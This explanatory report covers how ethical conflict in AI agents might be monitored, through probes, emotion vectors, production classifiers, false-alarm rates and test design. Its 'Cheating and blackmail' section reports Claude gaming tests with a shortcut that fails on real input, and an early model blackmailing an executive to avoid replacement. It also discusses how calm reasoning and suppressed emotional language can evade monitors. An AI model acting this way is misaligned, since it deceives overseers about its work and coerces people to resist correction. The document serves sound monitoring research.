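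Anthropic's research tool, now called Anthropic Insights, reduces the exposure by having Claude read the conversations and report only grouped results. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the three outside studies. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that those published results were safe, but the exercise didn't test how Anthropic handles the original conversations.

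The protection makes errors harder to find, because nobody can open a conversation and check its label. According to the appendix, if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong, so a question about ethical conflict should allow the answer "none". The group descriptions can also exaggerate harm, partly because the instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Researchers in the pilot first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

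Dropping small groups also removes rare episodes, which may be the ones that most need attention. A monitor that has to act on a single conversation can't drop it, but it could keep less of it. The customer-service monitor, for example, could store the slogan, the rule and the verdict, and delete the rest of the chat once the appeal period ends.

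## Reading conflict inside a language model

The operator of a language model can record both its conversations and the numbers it computes while it processes a message and writes a reply. If those numbers changed in a recognisable way whenever the model faced an ethical conflict, a monitor could use them as a sign of conflict.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything a person could name, but the whole list can carry information about the text, such as whether a request is harmful.

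A linear probe extracts one piece of this information. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes the method: pick a layer, record its activations for a set of labelled examples, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

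A second formula turns the score into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a probe for "this text describes a lie" used only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. For activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probability is about 0.88. A real probe does the same kind of calculation with thousands of activations. The model already computes these activations, so running a probe adds very little computation.

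An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label. The model may not use that information when producing an answer. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the label in the examples, such as particular words.

### Two moral theories and one score

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 paper by Weilun Xu, Alexander Rusnak and Frédéric Kaplan, uses probes to look for conflict between moral theories. The researchers studied six models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained separate probes for deontology (judging by rules), utilitarianism (judging by consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality.

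The examples came from ETHICS, a public collection of moral test questions, and none of the prompts named an ethical theory. A deontology prompt contained a scenario, an excuse and the question of whether the scenario should occur. A utilitarian prompt contained two scenarios and the question of which was preferable. In Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two largest models, the probes reached about 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

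The deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue questions, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of the justice questions, which is close to guessing. If the model had only a general sense of good and bad, each probe should work about equally well on every theory.

The conflict score uses the deontology and utilitarian probes:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

The two probes' probabilities are p_d and p_u. Each probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 when the probability is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0 or 1. Multiplying by the lower confidence keeps the score small if either probe is unsure. The probabilities in this table are invented.

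| Case | p_d | p_u | Gap | c_d | c_u | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and opposed | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| One probe unsure | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Confident and agreed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Two probes on the same side of 0.5 can never score above 0.125, so any higher score means that they made opposite predictions.

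Ethical conflict is broader than disagreement between two theories, though. Rob, the care robot, has a duty to relieve pain and a duty to get permission first, and cannot meet both. Because both duties are rules, a deontology probe might give a value near 0.5, and the score might be near zero despite the conflict. The same could happen with the two drowning people, where neither theory clearly favours one rescue.

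The gap between the probabilities also may not measure moral disagreement, because the probes learned to answer different questions. The utilitarian probe learned which of two scenarios is the pleasant one, while the deontology probe learned whether a single scenario should occur. Any given prompt fits at most one of these questions. The confidence factor may fail to screen out prompts that don't suit a probe, since Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan found that probes stayed highly confident even when they failed on another theory's questions.

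### Do the answers waver?

If this internal disagreement affects behaviour, a model should answer less consistently when a scenario's conflict score is high. To test this, the researchers took 100 scenarios from the top quarter of scores and 100 from the bottom quarter. The model answered each scenario ten times at a temperature of 1.2, a setting that makes its less likely words somewhat more likely.

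They measured the spread of the answers as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the ten answers that chose option i. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.47, seven to three gives 0.88, and five to five gives 1.

Entropy was higher for the high-conflict scenarios in all three models for which the paper reports the comparison.

| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation of conflict and entropy | 95% interval | Difference between groups (Cohen's d) |
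|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 0.54 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If entropy followed a bell curve, a d of 0.58 would mean that a random high-conflict scenario produced more varied answers than a random low-conflict one about 66% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the score is a weak guide to any single case. The correlations may be inflated, because leaving out the middle half of the scenarios usually makes a correlation larger.

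Filtering for usable answers cut the sample from 200 scenarios to 62 in two of the models, although fewer than 5% of the answers were unusable. Even if one unusable answer was enough to exclude a scenario, about 120 should have remained (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) if the unusable answers were spread evenly. Unusable answers included refusals, which might be a sign of conflict, so the filter could have removed some of the most relevant scenarios.

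The conflict score needs only one pass through the model, before any answer exists, whereas measuring entropy directly means generating the answer ten times. But the score is a useful substitute for entropy only if it works on ordinary text and measures conflict, and both are in doubt.

### What else could explain the link

A difficult scenario, such as a long, ambiguous story about who borrowed whose car, may make the probes disagree and the answers vary without any conflict. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan did not control for difficulty, and their preliminary analysis suggests that it may explain some or all of the link between probe disagreement and varying answers.

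The probes' predictions also depend partly on wording. When the researchers rephrased the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing typical of each part of ETHICS as well as, or instead of, its moral content. This is a serious problem for a monitor because real users don't phrase their requests like benchmark scenarios.

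A third check was "steering", which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. If a probe's weights matched something the model uses for moral judgment, pushing the activations in the direction of those weights should improve its judgments. Instead, steering changed the model's preference between answers A and B and did not improve its ethical accuracy. This fits the suspicion that the probes partly learned the format of the questions.

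The score is not very stable either. When the researchers retrained the probes for Llama-3.3-70B on resampled data, the new scores correlated at about 0.76. But the sets of scenarios in the bottom quarter had an overlap of only 0.29, measured as the number of shared scenarios divided by the number in either set. For two sets of equal size, that means about 45% of their members were shared. If a monitor used the bottom quarter as its "no conflict" group, retraining would therefore replace most of that group.

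The study also used only one pair of theories, one temperature and one collection of scenarios, which has a Western outlook. The researchers fairly describe the conflict score as a possible diagnostic tool that still needs validation.

### Recognising a dilemma in a text

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes directly on dilemmas. The study paired the six values of Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 short scenarios for each of the 15 pairs, and each scenario had a matched neutral sentence. In one scenario, which resembles Rob's case, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony.

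The 15 probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with a mean accuracy of 94.2% in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and 95.8% in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model of a different design from the same developer.

These figures are probably too high. Each probe had only about four test examples, and its accuracy is the best result from 16 layers. The study's single-value probes had 16 test texts each, so even a perfect score was compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the results as a sign that dilemmas are easy to detect, not as precise measurements.

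The comparison is also too easy for monitoring, because a probe that responded to any moral content would separate the nurse's story from a neutral sentence as well as one that detected conflict. A test of whether a probe detects conflict should include moral stories with only one value at stake, such as one about a nurse who gives an approved painkiller to a patient in pain.

The probes' weights offer some indirect evidence. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. On average, 11.8% of a dilemma's direction came from the directions of its two values, compared with 4.4% for pairs of values unrelated to the dilemma. The model therefore represents the nurse's story partly as a story about care and authority.

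Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% or so as the tension between the values. But the paper suggests that much of it comes from writing style, because the dilemmas were short narratives while the single-value examples were plain statements. Keeping only the part of each direction related to the six values eliminated the separation between dilemmas and single values. Style is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as tension.

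Even a perfect dilemma probe would show only that the text contains a dilemma. A person can read about the nurse without having to decide anything. The models in this study were base models, which predict how a text continues and have had no training as assistants, so nothing obliged them to do anything about the patient. A deployed assistant does have instructions and tasks, and it can encounter all four of these combinations:

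| | The text describes a dilemma | The text describes no dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant faces a conflict | It controls a medicine cabinet, and the nurse asks it to release the unapproved drug | Its instructions are to recommend the company's product, and a customer asks which brand is best |
| The assistant faces no conflict | A student asks it to correct the spelling in an essay about the nurse | A cook asks it to double a recipe |

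A dilemma probe would probably respond to both cases in the left column, but a conflict monitor should respond to both cases in the top row. A monitor that relied on the dilemma probe alone would raise a false alarm over the student's essay and miss the customer's question.

The models that Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan tested had to choose an answer, which is somewhat closer to being in conflict. But they were answering test questions, and their choices had no effect on their situation.

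### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for internal signs of a model's situation in a different way. They studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

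They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, where the emotion should be clear. The emotion vector is the difference from the overall average:

"desperate" vector = average activations in "desperate" stories − average across all emotions

To reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion, they also removed the main patterns of variation in neutral text. They measured how active "desperate" is at some point in a conversation by calculating how far the model's activations extend in the direction of the vector.

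The vectors passed the kind of test that the ethics probes failed. The researchers gave the model messages that differed only in a number, such as the amount of Tylenol a user had taken. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Since the wording hardly changed, the vectors must reflect some of the message's meaning.

Sofroniew and colleagues also studied whose state the activations represent. Using eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from that of the reply, they measured the vectors at the end of the message and again just before the reply. The two measurements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The later one correlated more strongly with the emotional tone of the reply (0.87 against 0.59). A dilemma probe might also work better just before the reply, where activations are more likely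 to concern what the assistant is about to do. Researchers would still have to test this with cases like the student's essay.

### Cheating and blackmail

Anthropic's study summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes how Claude responded to programming tasks with requirements it could not satisfy. One task was to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that the numbers in the tests shared a mathematical property, and it used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on ordinary lists.

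This task is difficult, and it is also close to an ethical conflict. The model ought to meet the user's requirements and deliver a function that really works, but it cannot do both. It could resolve the conflict honestly by reporting that the time limit is impossible to meet.

Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. To find out whether this activation affected behaviour, the researchers added emotion vectors to the model's activations. Across a set of similar tasks, adding "desperate" increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it.

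In the blackmail scenario, the model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic says the released version rarely uses blackmail in these tests.

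"Desperate" first became active while the model read the executive's own desperate emails. It became active again as the model wrote its reply, and peaked when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. A monitor that used the highest value in the conversation would confuse the executive's desperation with Alex's.

Other emotions had less regular effects. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. A monitor that added up the negative emotions would therefore get some cases backwards, because a drop in nervousness can mean that blackmail is more likely.

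These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and observed different behaviour. They still do not establish how well the vectors would work as an alarm. Raising "desperate" activity artificially through steering makes cheating more likely, but an alarm's reliability depends on how often naturally high activity comes before misconduct and how often it occurs when nothing is wrong. "Desperate" also became active when Claude was running out of its token budget in a long programming session, an ordinary event.

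### When the text stays calm

When the researchers reduced "calm", some of the additional cheating came with obviously emotional text, including capitalised outbursts and the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?". Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed orderly and showed no emotion.

An output-only monitor that looked for signs of distress would miss these cases. It might still detect the cheating if it examined the code closely, and it could recognise a blackmail email. But the shortcut passed the tests, so a quick check would find nothing wrong, and there may be little time to stop the email once it is written. Internal activity could provide an earlier warning and help a reviewer choose which code to examine. Anthropic suggests using the vectors to trigger extra scrutiny of the model's output.

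The company also warns against training a model to suppress emotional language, because this could teach it to hide its internal states instead of removing them. Such training might stop a text monitor's alarms without reducing cheating.

None of this shows that Claude feels desperate. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, and the researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that would amount to a mood. The same method could extract a vector for hunger from stories about hungry people, although a language model cannot be hungry. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on people's emotions and driven by these internal representations, and they say that this does not imply subjective experience.

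Whether the vectors represent emotions matters for monitoring, even if the question of feeling is left open. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes that they may instead track features of the situation, such as how severe the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether the consequences are reversible. Stories about desperate people usually involve tight constraints, so the extraction method cannot separate the two explanations. If the vectors do track the situation, a monitor based on emotions would miss any important features of it that have no counterpart in human feelings, and measuring the constraints directly might work better.

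*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted similar vectors from two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main difference between the vectors corresponded fairly well to how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions were, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. This makes the method more widely usable, but anyone monitoring either model would still need evidence that particular vectors predict misconduct in that model.

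### Access and cost in a deployed monitor

Such a monitor first needs access to the model's activations. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers has that access, but a company that rents a chatbot usually does not. That company and any outside auditor would have to rely on the developer's monitor or persuade the developer to share the results.

Neither access nor cost is a major obstacle for a developer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work at Google DeepMind informed the use of probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not ethical conflict. The work shows that a company can run activation monitors in a real product, and it also reveals problems that a conflict monitor would share.

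Text length is one factor that affects how well probes work. Some probes score each token and then average the scores. Suppose that 20 tokens about a conflict score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off above 0. In a text of 40 tokens, the average is 2, so the monitor raises the alarm. In a text of 400 tokens, the same 20 tokens don't trigger the alarm because the average is −0.7. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, and they got better results from designs that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. Length matters a great deal for conflict monitoring because an agent may work for hours and face a conflict at only one step.

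### Thresholds and false alarms

A probe produces a score, and someone has to decide which score triggers an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised the weighted total of missed attacks and false alarms, with the greatest weight on false alarms for harmless requests. A conflict monitor's developer would face a similar choice, and the right weights would differ between a hospital assistant and a chatbot that recommends films.

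A threshold that works for one kind of text may fail for another. Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on plain moral statements to the narrative dilemmas. The probes for authority and loyalty classified the texts little better than chance. Yet on average across the six values, more than 90% of the moral texts still scored higher than their neutral partners. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

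Kramár and colleagues reduce errors by setting two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model reads and decides only the requests in between. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty was large.

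This arrangement would also save money in a conflict monitor. But if "desperate" activity falls in the middle range and the second model sees only calm, orderly reasoning, it may dismiss a case that the internal measurement was supposed to catch. The second model should therefore examine what the agent did, such as the code it wrote, as well as the tone of its reasoning.

Probes can also flag harmless text because it sounds alarming. Tsatsos trained probes on harmful requests and on harmless ones with similar words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes still flagged between 29% and 42% of a separate collection of prompts that sounded harmful but were not. A conflict probe could similarly flag philosophy homework, novels and news about moral dilemmas.

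The share of alarms that are false can also be much higher in deployment than in a test scenario, because real cases may be much rarer. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of blackmail attempts and wrongly goes off in 10% of other runs. About 69% of its alarms would be correct in a test where 22% of runs involve blackmail attempts, but fewer than one in a thousand would be correct in deployment if only one conversation in 10,000 involves an attempt.

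### When the model changes

Developers regularly replace their models, and a probe trained on the old version may not work on the new one. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from those base models. The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. This suggests that a developer may not need to train a new probe for every release.

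The threshold is less durable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful requests flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured this false-alarm rate again after a model update. In the first phase, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, which used different kinds of update and a different input format, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one.

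In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would then have about 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, did not reveal this increase. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

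Both results are possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

Emotion vectors could have the same problem. Anthropic found that the later stages of Claude's training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active. A threshold for "desperate" or "calm" that works for one version could be far too sensitive for the next, even if the vector still represents the same emotion.

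Shire and Kim found that a simple remedy was to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. In the first phase, this returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons. A conflict monitor would need a stored set of conversations that resembled the assistant's real work and that people had judged free of ethical conflict. Resetting the threshold would control only the false alarms. To find out how many conflicts the monitor now missed, the developer would also need conversations in which the assistant was known to be in conflict.

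## What evidence would show that a monitor works

A developer who wants to test a monitor on agents known to be in ethical conflict has few examples to follow. The table compares one system from each of the seven cases.

| Case | Sign | Monitoring level | Ground truth | Conflicts injected | False alarms measured | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (Davison and colleagues) | Processor, memory, disk and network use | Host software | None | No, only planned | No | No |
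| Four-level model (Davison and colleagues) | A different one at each level | All levels, from hardware to people outside | None | No | No | No |
| Hesitating robot (Winfield and colleagues) | Changes of target | The agent's program | The set-up, with two proxies in danger | Yes | No | No |
| Chat exits (Ensign and colleagues) | The model leaves the conversation | The agent's program | None for conflict | No | Only accidental exits | Yes, as a feature of Claude |
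| Written rules (De Sanctis and colleagues) | A rule that applies | Separate software around the agent | Obligations derived from the same rules | No, random conditions | Yes, but only against the rules | No |
| Conversations (Huang and colleagues) | Resistance to the user | Outside the agent | Six reviewers' opinions of 80 conversations | No | No | On real conversations, afterwards |
| Probes (*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*) | Disagreement between two probes | The agent's program | None, with varying answers as a substitute | No, benchmark questions | No | No |

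Winfield's team deliberately put a robot into conflict, but they were studying its choices and had no monitor to test. Zhang and colleagues also created conflicts on purpose, but they included no conflict-free requests, so they could not detect false alarms. Only the rule system has a known correct answer for every case. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write that most work on building ethics into machines is evaluated informally or not at all.

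Before anyone relies on a monitor for ethical conflict, its builders should be able to show that:

- it catches most of the conflicts that testers create on purpose;
- it rarely raises an alarm during ordinary work;
- it doesn't mistake a difficult choice for an ethical conflict;
- it works on kinds of conflict that its builders did not use in developing it;
- its alarms come early enough for somebody to act;
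- its verdicts agree with answers from people who did not build it.

They should also be able to say which requirements the monitor can never settle, however long it runs.

### When conflicts are rare

Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, and 1 in 10,000 involves an ethical conflict. The monitor catches 95% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions.

| | Conflict | No conflict |
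|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. The 20 hospital robots in the earlier example make 4,000 decisions a day between them, so they would take 250 days to make a million. If their conflicts were this rare, the staff would get about 40 alarms a day, with a real one every two or three days.

The general formula is

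share of alarms that are real = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of decisions that involve a conflict, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, f has to equal dp/(1 − p), which is about 0.0095% here. The false-alarm rate would therefore have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Better detection hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 conflicts but still had a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 0.99% of its alarms.

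In a test where half the cases are conflicts, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Builders should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that users can work out what share of alarms would be correct in their own setting. Users also need an estimate of how often conflicts occur, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption. If it were right, labelling 10,000 randomly chosen decisions would turn up only one conflict on average.

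Having a second monitor recheck the flagged decisions can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the alarms are then real, but the two monitors together miss about ten conflicts instead of five.

### What 750 error-free tests leave open

De Sanctis and colleagues' rule system gave the expected obligations in all 750 test cases. This does not show that its error rate is zero. If the system fails in a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of n tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

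(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", the upper limit on the error rate with 750 tests is 3/750, or 0.4%. At that rate, there would be up to 16 wrong responses a day among the hospital robots' 4,000 decisions.

Even this limit applies only to cases like those in the test, which left out errors of perception. It also averages over all the rules. If only about 12 of the 750 cases reached the nurse alert in the exercise rule, as coin tosses would suggest, the limit for that alert is about 22%. (For so few cases the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

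Testing every combination of conditions would be better than random sampling for software like this, because a fixed set of rules should always give the same answer to the same conditions. If each of the 23 clauses had one yes-or-no condition of its own, there would be 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million. At the measured average of 1.68 milliseconds for running the rules, testing them all would take about four hours. This would eliminate the statistical uncertainty about whether the code follows the rules, but it would not reveal a bad rule.

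By the rule of three, testers also need about 30,000 conflict-free cases without a false alarm to support a claim that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. To support a claim that it catches at least 95% of conflicts, they need about 60 conflicts without a miss. Creating those conflicts on purpose takes far less work than waiting for them to occur naturally. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 600,000 decisions to produce 60 conflicts, and people would have to examine every decision to find them.

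### Injecting conflicts

A basic experiment needs three kinds of trial. For Rob, the care robot that may not give a painkiller without permission, they could look like this:

| Condition | Situation |
|---|---|
| Easy choice | The patient is in severe pain, permission has arrived, and there is one suitable painkiller |
| Hard choice without moral content | Rob has to plan a cleaning round of six empty rooms, and several routes are almost equally short |
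| Ethical conflict | The patient is in severe pain, permission has not arrived, and the connection is down |

An actor plays the patient and the painkiller is a dummy, so nobody suffers if Rob chooses badly. The trials should match in everything the monitor might pick up by accident, such as the number of options, the amount of sensor data and the time allowed. The hard choices should be as difficult for the agent as the conflicts. Testers can check the difficulty in pilot runs by measuring how long the planner searches, or how often the agent changes its choice when it repeats the same task.

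Suppose testers try two monitors and get these invented results.

| Share of trials with an alarm | Easy choice | Hard choice | Ethical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 5% | 60% | 62% |
| Monitor B | 5% | 8% | 62% |

If the testers compared only easy choices with conflicts, the two monitors would look equally good. But a conflict involves clashing duties and is usually also harder to decide than an easy choice, so either difference could cause the alarms. Comparing easy choices with hard ones shows whether a monitor responds to difficulty, but not whether it responds to conflict. Only comparing hard choices with conflicts isolates the effect of clashing duties, because the difficulty is then about the same. This comparison shows that monitor A detects difficulty and monitor B detects something more specific.

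Monitor B might still be detecting moral content rather than conflict. To check for this, the easy choice above also involves a patient in pain, and monitor B rarely raises an alarm there. A stricter experiment would add hard choices with moral content but no conflict, such as calculating a complicated dose, and conflicts with an obvious answer, such as whether to delay a delivery to help an injured pedestrian. The second group would show whether a monitor detects conflicts that the agent settles easily.

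The link between probe disagreement and varying answers shows why the matching matters. In Mistral-7B the correlation was 0.362, with no control for difficulty. A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for a third factor:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) ÷ √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Here x is the conflict score, y is the variation in the answers and z is the difficulty. If difficulty had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other two, the partial correlation would be 0.24. If it had a correlation of 0.6 with each, the partial correlation would be 0.003, and difficulty would explain almost all of the link. Nobody has published the actual correlations with difficulty. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan suggest measuring difficulty by perplexity (how unexpected the model finds the text) and by the gap between the model's scores for its top two answers. Testers could use the same measures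 to choose hard questions that match the conflicts.

The number of trials needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between alarm rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 350 trials in each condition. The trials should be in random order, with ordinary work in between, so that neither the agent nor the monitor can recognise a test from its timing.

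Testers also need to check whether the agent registered the facts that created the conflict. If Rob's microphone failed and he never registered the patient's pain, both duties still applied to him, so the trial still counts as a conflict. But a monitor that reads only Rob's internal states could not have detected it. Recording these trials separately shows whether the sensors or the monitor need improvement.

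### New conflicts and late alarms

A monitor can score well on a test by learning patterns specific to the test cases instead of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Builders usually guard against this by holding back some cases during development, but a random selection isn't enough because those cases resemble the ones the builders used. If the builders worked with conflicts between pain relief and permission, the held-out set should contain other kinds, such as conflicts between privacy and safety or between the needs of two patients who need help at once.

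Before their experiments, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan set three conditions for taking the ethics probes seriously: the probes should transfer between some moral theories but not others, their disagreement should predict inconsistent answers, and the pattern should appear in different families of models. The results broadly met all three, and only later checks showed that the probes depended on wording. Testers should therefore include rephrased cases and cases from an unrelated source from the start, and report the results for these separately from those for familiar cases.

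Testers should also measure how long the monitor takes to raise the alarm. This delay runs from the moment the agent can no longer meet all its duties until the alarm goes off. For Rob, it begins when the patient is in severe pain and the connection has failed. Testers should compare the delay with the time available for a useful response. In the published run of Winfield's robot, the robot had missed its chance to save either proxy 4.8 seconds after the first sign of danger to both. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 conflicts but 40 of those alarms come too late, it detects only 55 in time.

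Average delays can hide the cases that matter. The rule system responded within 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases, but the component that works out the obligations sometimes took up to 297 milliseconds. De Sanctis and colleagues trace most of these slow runs to the first steps after the program starts. None of the slow runs delayed the robot in the test, because they produced no obligation. But a tester who discarded the first runs as a warm-up would miss the delay that matters when somebody has just switched on a robot in an emergency.

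### When people disagree about the answer

Injection supplies part of the ground truth. The experimenter knows that Rob has two duties and cannot meet both, and people can agree on that even if they disagree about which duty should take priority. But they may also disagree about whether a duty applies or whether the agent handled the conflict acceptably, and then someone has to decide the right verdict.

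Dyoub and Lisi list ordinary people, experts in the field and legal standards as possible sources for a reference model, each with its own limits. Their example uses experts. When a competent adult refuses her medicine, a care robot has to decide whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. The robot's rules considered only how ill the patient was and her mental condition, while the reference model also considered the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Comparing the two revealed the missing factor and a missing rule. After the researchers added both, another error appeared. In one test case, the reference model required a score above 0.7 for "try again later", on a scale from 0 to 1, but the robot's rules gave 0.64.

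An independent answer key can catch mistakes that checking a program against its own rules would miss. But this key tested the robot's reasoning on only two cases, and the second result depended on the threshold of 0.7. The robot would have passed with a threshold of 0.6, which a different expert might have chosen.

A panel relies less on one person's judgment if its members judge separately. The four experts who reviewed the care robot's SLEEC rules did not judge separately, because the researchers revised the rules between interviews. The last expert suggested only minor changes, but that is weak evidence of agreement, since the rules already included the earlier experts' suggestions. A panel that labels test cases should see the same unrevised cases, give its answers before any discussion, and include people with different experience, such as nurses and patients.

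An older idea is to compare the machine with people. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version in 2000. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) summarises their argument that a morally competent machine should produce moral judgments that nobody can distinguish from human ones. Michael Anderson and colleagues proposed a variant in which the machine passes if enough of its answers to a set of dilemmas match an ethicist's. The number of matches would be misleading for a monitor of rare conflicts, because if 1% of the cases were conflicts, a monitor that never raised an alarm would match a perfect ethicist 99% of the time.

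Language models have exposed another weakness of the Moral Turing Test. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), which describes the first such test built around a language model, notes that a machine could fail because its answers seem better than a person's. This could realistically happen, since people in one study rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, slightly above that of an expert ethicist.

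People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote an answer. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked 230 participants to judge answers to moral scenarios and to guess which came from a machine. They preferred the language models' answers overall, but were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it. Subtle differences in language influenced both their guesses and their agreement. People who label cases for a monitor should therefore judge a neutral description of the situation and the action, because the agent's own wording could still influence them even if its source were hidden.

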